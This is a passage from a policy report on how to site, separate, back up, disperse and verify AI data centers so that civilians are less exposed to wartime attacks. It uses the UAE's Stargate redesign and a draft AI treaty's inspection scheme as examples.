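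A building with only AI chips could still run models that hospitals depend on. Banning that use too would be expensive. Suppose a company trains models on a gigawatt campus for eight months of the year and serves customers from it for the other four. Leaving the chips idle for those four months would waste about $1.6 billion a year, at the earlier estimate of $400 million a month, though the company would probably fill some of that time with more training. A cheaper rule would let the campus serve customers as long as essential services could quickly move elsewhere.

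### Keeping military work off commercial clouds

Lawfare, a national security publication, points out that cloud providers may keep military and civilian data on the same physical machines and separate them only with software, such as access controls. SMEX wants strict separation, through government regulation or the data center operators' own policies. UNIDIR raises the possibility that the law already requires physically separate data centers, but doesn't settle the question.

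Separating military from civilian computing would be expensive for armed forces because, according to UNIDIR, only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale the military needs. An army could instead rent a whole building from a provider and keep civilian customers out of it. The providers may not want to lose military business altogether, since The Intercept (2026) describes Amazon, Google and Meta as eager partners of the Pentagon.

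The benefit for civilians depends on whether the attacker distinguishes between military and civilian data centers. CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would. Iran's March list of 29 targets included six IBM sites, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, and four for Google. An Iranian news agency had justified such attacks by saying that American companies supplied technology to the Israeli military. An attacker who chooses targets by company could still hit a building that the military no longer uses.

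Military separation fits well with remote siting, because the law of war already gives governments a reason to keep military data centers away from crowded areas. But moving an army's AI chips onto a base makes them harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers on sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see other secrets. A remote site away from both civilians and military bases would avoid both problems.

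### Backing up essential services

Ukraine has moved data to cloud sites at home and abroad, which CSIS counts among the reasons the country has been able to keep fighting. Hospitals, banks and emergency services can do the same. This protects people who depend on a data center, wherever the center is built.

Storing a backup copy of data is cheap. South Korea could have kept a second copy of the 858 terabytes it lost in the Daejeon fire for about $206,000 a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping spare servers ready to take over costs much more, so a government might require them only for services such as emergency calls, prescriptions and payments. CSIS also suggests that the US government consider acting as a backup insurer if companies' policies don't cover acts of war. That would help companies rebuild, but it wouldn't restore lost data such as patient records.

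Storing backups abroad also carries risk. UNIDIR warns that an enemy may attack data centers in neutral countries if they support the other side's armed forces. An enemy has little reason to attack a data center that holds only hospital records, so governments should store civilian and military backups separately.

AI services are harder to back up, but some developers publish their models' weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The draft treaty's commentary prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and the treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. A large hospital group could therefore keep a fallback model on its own machines.

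Backups also make remote siting a safer choice. In the earlier example of a general cloud site, a 10% rise in the chance of attack cancelled the benefit of moving it. If backups cut the remaining harm from 500 to 100, the chance of attack would have to rise by 50% to cancel that benefit.

### The UAE's redesign

The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that would cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it with American partners, starting with the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE.

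In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing its construction site on a map. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had targeted it during the war. A data center in the desert can therefore still be dangerously close to a military target. A siting rule should account for distance from bases as well as from homes.

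Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with extra protection. The rest will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

- putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains
- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
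- blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling

The reported changes are not certain. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't find out how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the project as a 5-gigawatt campus.

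The redesign seems intended mainly to protect the asset. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, summarises the reasoning as "a target you cannot miss is a bad thing to build". A former American official told Reuters that Gulf states want to reduce the risk and reassure investors and foreign partners. None of the reported changes specifically concerns people living near the sites. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that the builders took steps to protect workers at the height of the war, but it reported these steps separately from the redesign.

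Splitting the campus could still benefit some civilians if the network hosts public services, because losing one site would do less damage than losing the whole campus. Neighbors could be better or worse off, depending on where the new sites go. If 300 people live close to one campus, and 300 live close to each of ten smaller sites, splitting the campus exposes 3,000 people instead of 300. Interceptors could also bring debris down on towns.

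Underground construction should protect staff and equipment from small drones. But a buried data center still has to release its heat, so an attacker could target the cooling equipment and power lines on the surface. An attacker determined to destroy the chips might use much heavier weapons, which would be worse for anyone living nearby.

### What dispersal does to remote siting

*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out geographically. A government could put all the new sites far from people, but it would have to pay to connect each one. The earlier estimate for a gigawatt campus 50 miles from the grid included $510 million for power lines and fiber. For five such campuses, these connections would cost about $2.6 billion, compared with $510 million for a single site with the same total capacity, if one set were enough. Smaller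 sites need smaller lines, but finding 25 suitable remote places is harder than finding one. Companies would be tempted to use industrial parks near cities, where the connections already exist.

Dispersal has also been poorly suited to training, but this is becoming less of a problem. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods to let data centers in different places work as one.

### Why protection can look like a bid for dominance

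A government that protects its data centers can alarm its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to keep rival superintelligence projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". They say that if a state hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiations, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider stronger action.

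The UAE has an obvious innocent reason to add air defenses, since Iran has already attacked targets there. After the attacks of 2026, the United States and China could give a similar reason. But concrete that stops a terrorist's drone also makes sabotage harder, and a rival can't tell from a satellite image which purpose the builder had.

Dispersal makes it harder to see what a rival is doing, but how much harder depends heavily on the number and size of the sites. According to the draft treaty's commentary, clusters of 100,000 H100s are easy to find, clusters of 10,000 are probably still fairly easy, clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, a 200-megawatt data center could hold about 140,000 H100s. The UAE could therefore split 5 gigawatts into 25 sites of this size, and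 each would still be easy to find.

Secret or very small sites are a bigger problem. Barnett warns that enough untracked chips could make it infeasible for governments to restrain AI development. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project that used many small clusters.

A government can spread out its data centers and keep them visible by declaring every location and admitting inspectors. But spreading them out makes them less vulnerable than Hendrycks and Khoja want, because a rival would have to hit 25 sites instead of one. Backups for hospitals and banks mostly avoid this conflict because they protect services without protecting the AI project.

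### Agreeing to leave some data centers alone

SMEX wants every data center to be off limits to attackers. UNIDIR suggests using a new United Nations forum on digital security to discuss voluntary norms for protecting infrastructure that has both civilian and military users.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Two countries competing in AI could make a similar agreement and exchange lists of data centers that support hospitals, payments and emergency services. If the agreement broke down, though, each side would have a list of places where an attack would hurt civilians most.

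A rival would also want proof that nobody was training a dangerous model in a protected building. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising check that relies on the cables between groups of chips. During training, each group has to share updates to all of the model's weights, but to answer users' questions, a group only needs to send and receive text.

Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 H100s. If each weight's update takes 16 bits, one full update is about 810 gigabytes. During training, each group has to send one every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second. Answering questions takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A connection limited to one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would be fast enough for the answers, but sending a single training update would take 75 days, or nearly five days if engineers compressed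 it to one bit per weight.

Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing the model or its users' data. They would still need cameras or regular visits, because a government could replace the cables, and developers might find ways to train with far less communication. The check also can't show what the model is used for. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could bring rapid progress without a large training run, so a rival that fears an intelligence recursion may not want to protect even a data center that only runs models.

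CSIS prefers to protect data centers by threatening retaliation. It wants Washington to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, and to respond to the first one with "decisive force". Like any promise of severe retaliation, this could turn an attack on a data center in an unpopulated area into a wider war. CSIS also recommends sharing more intelligence with the companies, which could give them time to evacuate their staff.

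### An AI data center alone in the desert

If a government separated AI training from everything else and moved it away from people, the training sites would be the easiest kind to inspect. Inspectors would have no bank records or military secrets to work around, and unexplained power use would be more suspicious. Distance would not be much of an obstacle. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, which is enough time to drive about 600 miles at 50 miles per hour.

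An attacker could strike the same site with the least collateral harm, endangering the staff but few neighbors and no essential services. The draft treaty's commentary describes this kind of vulnerability as an advantage, because concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, and a believable threat to disable them discourages cheating.

Even so, the draft by design doesn't require data centers to be far from cities. The commentary says that many are already near cities, and that other governments could probably shut down a violator's data centers without much collateral damage. That is plausible if they use a cyberattack or a raid on the power supply, but much less plausible if they fire missiles at a data center in a suburb.

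Inspections matter most at these isolated sites because little else would make a suspicious rival hesitate to attack. In the earlier example, remote siting had no net benefit when the rival wrongly suspected one innocent builder in six. If inspections cut that rate to one in 60, the chance of attack at the remote site would fall from 25% to 11.5%, and expected harm would fall from 5.5 to about 2.5. A government that plans to move civilian services out of a remote AI campus should therefore arrange for inspections to begin before the move.
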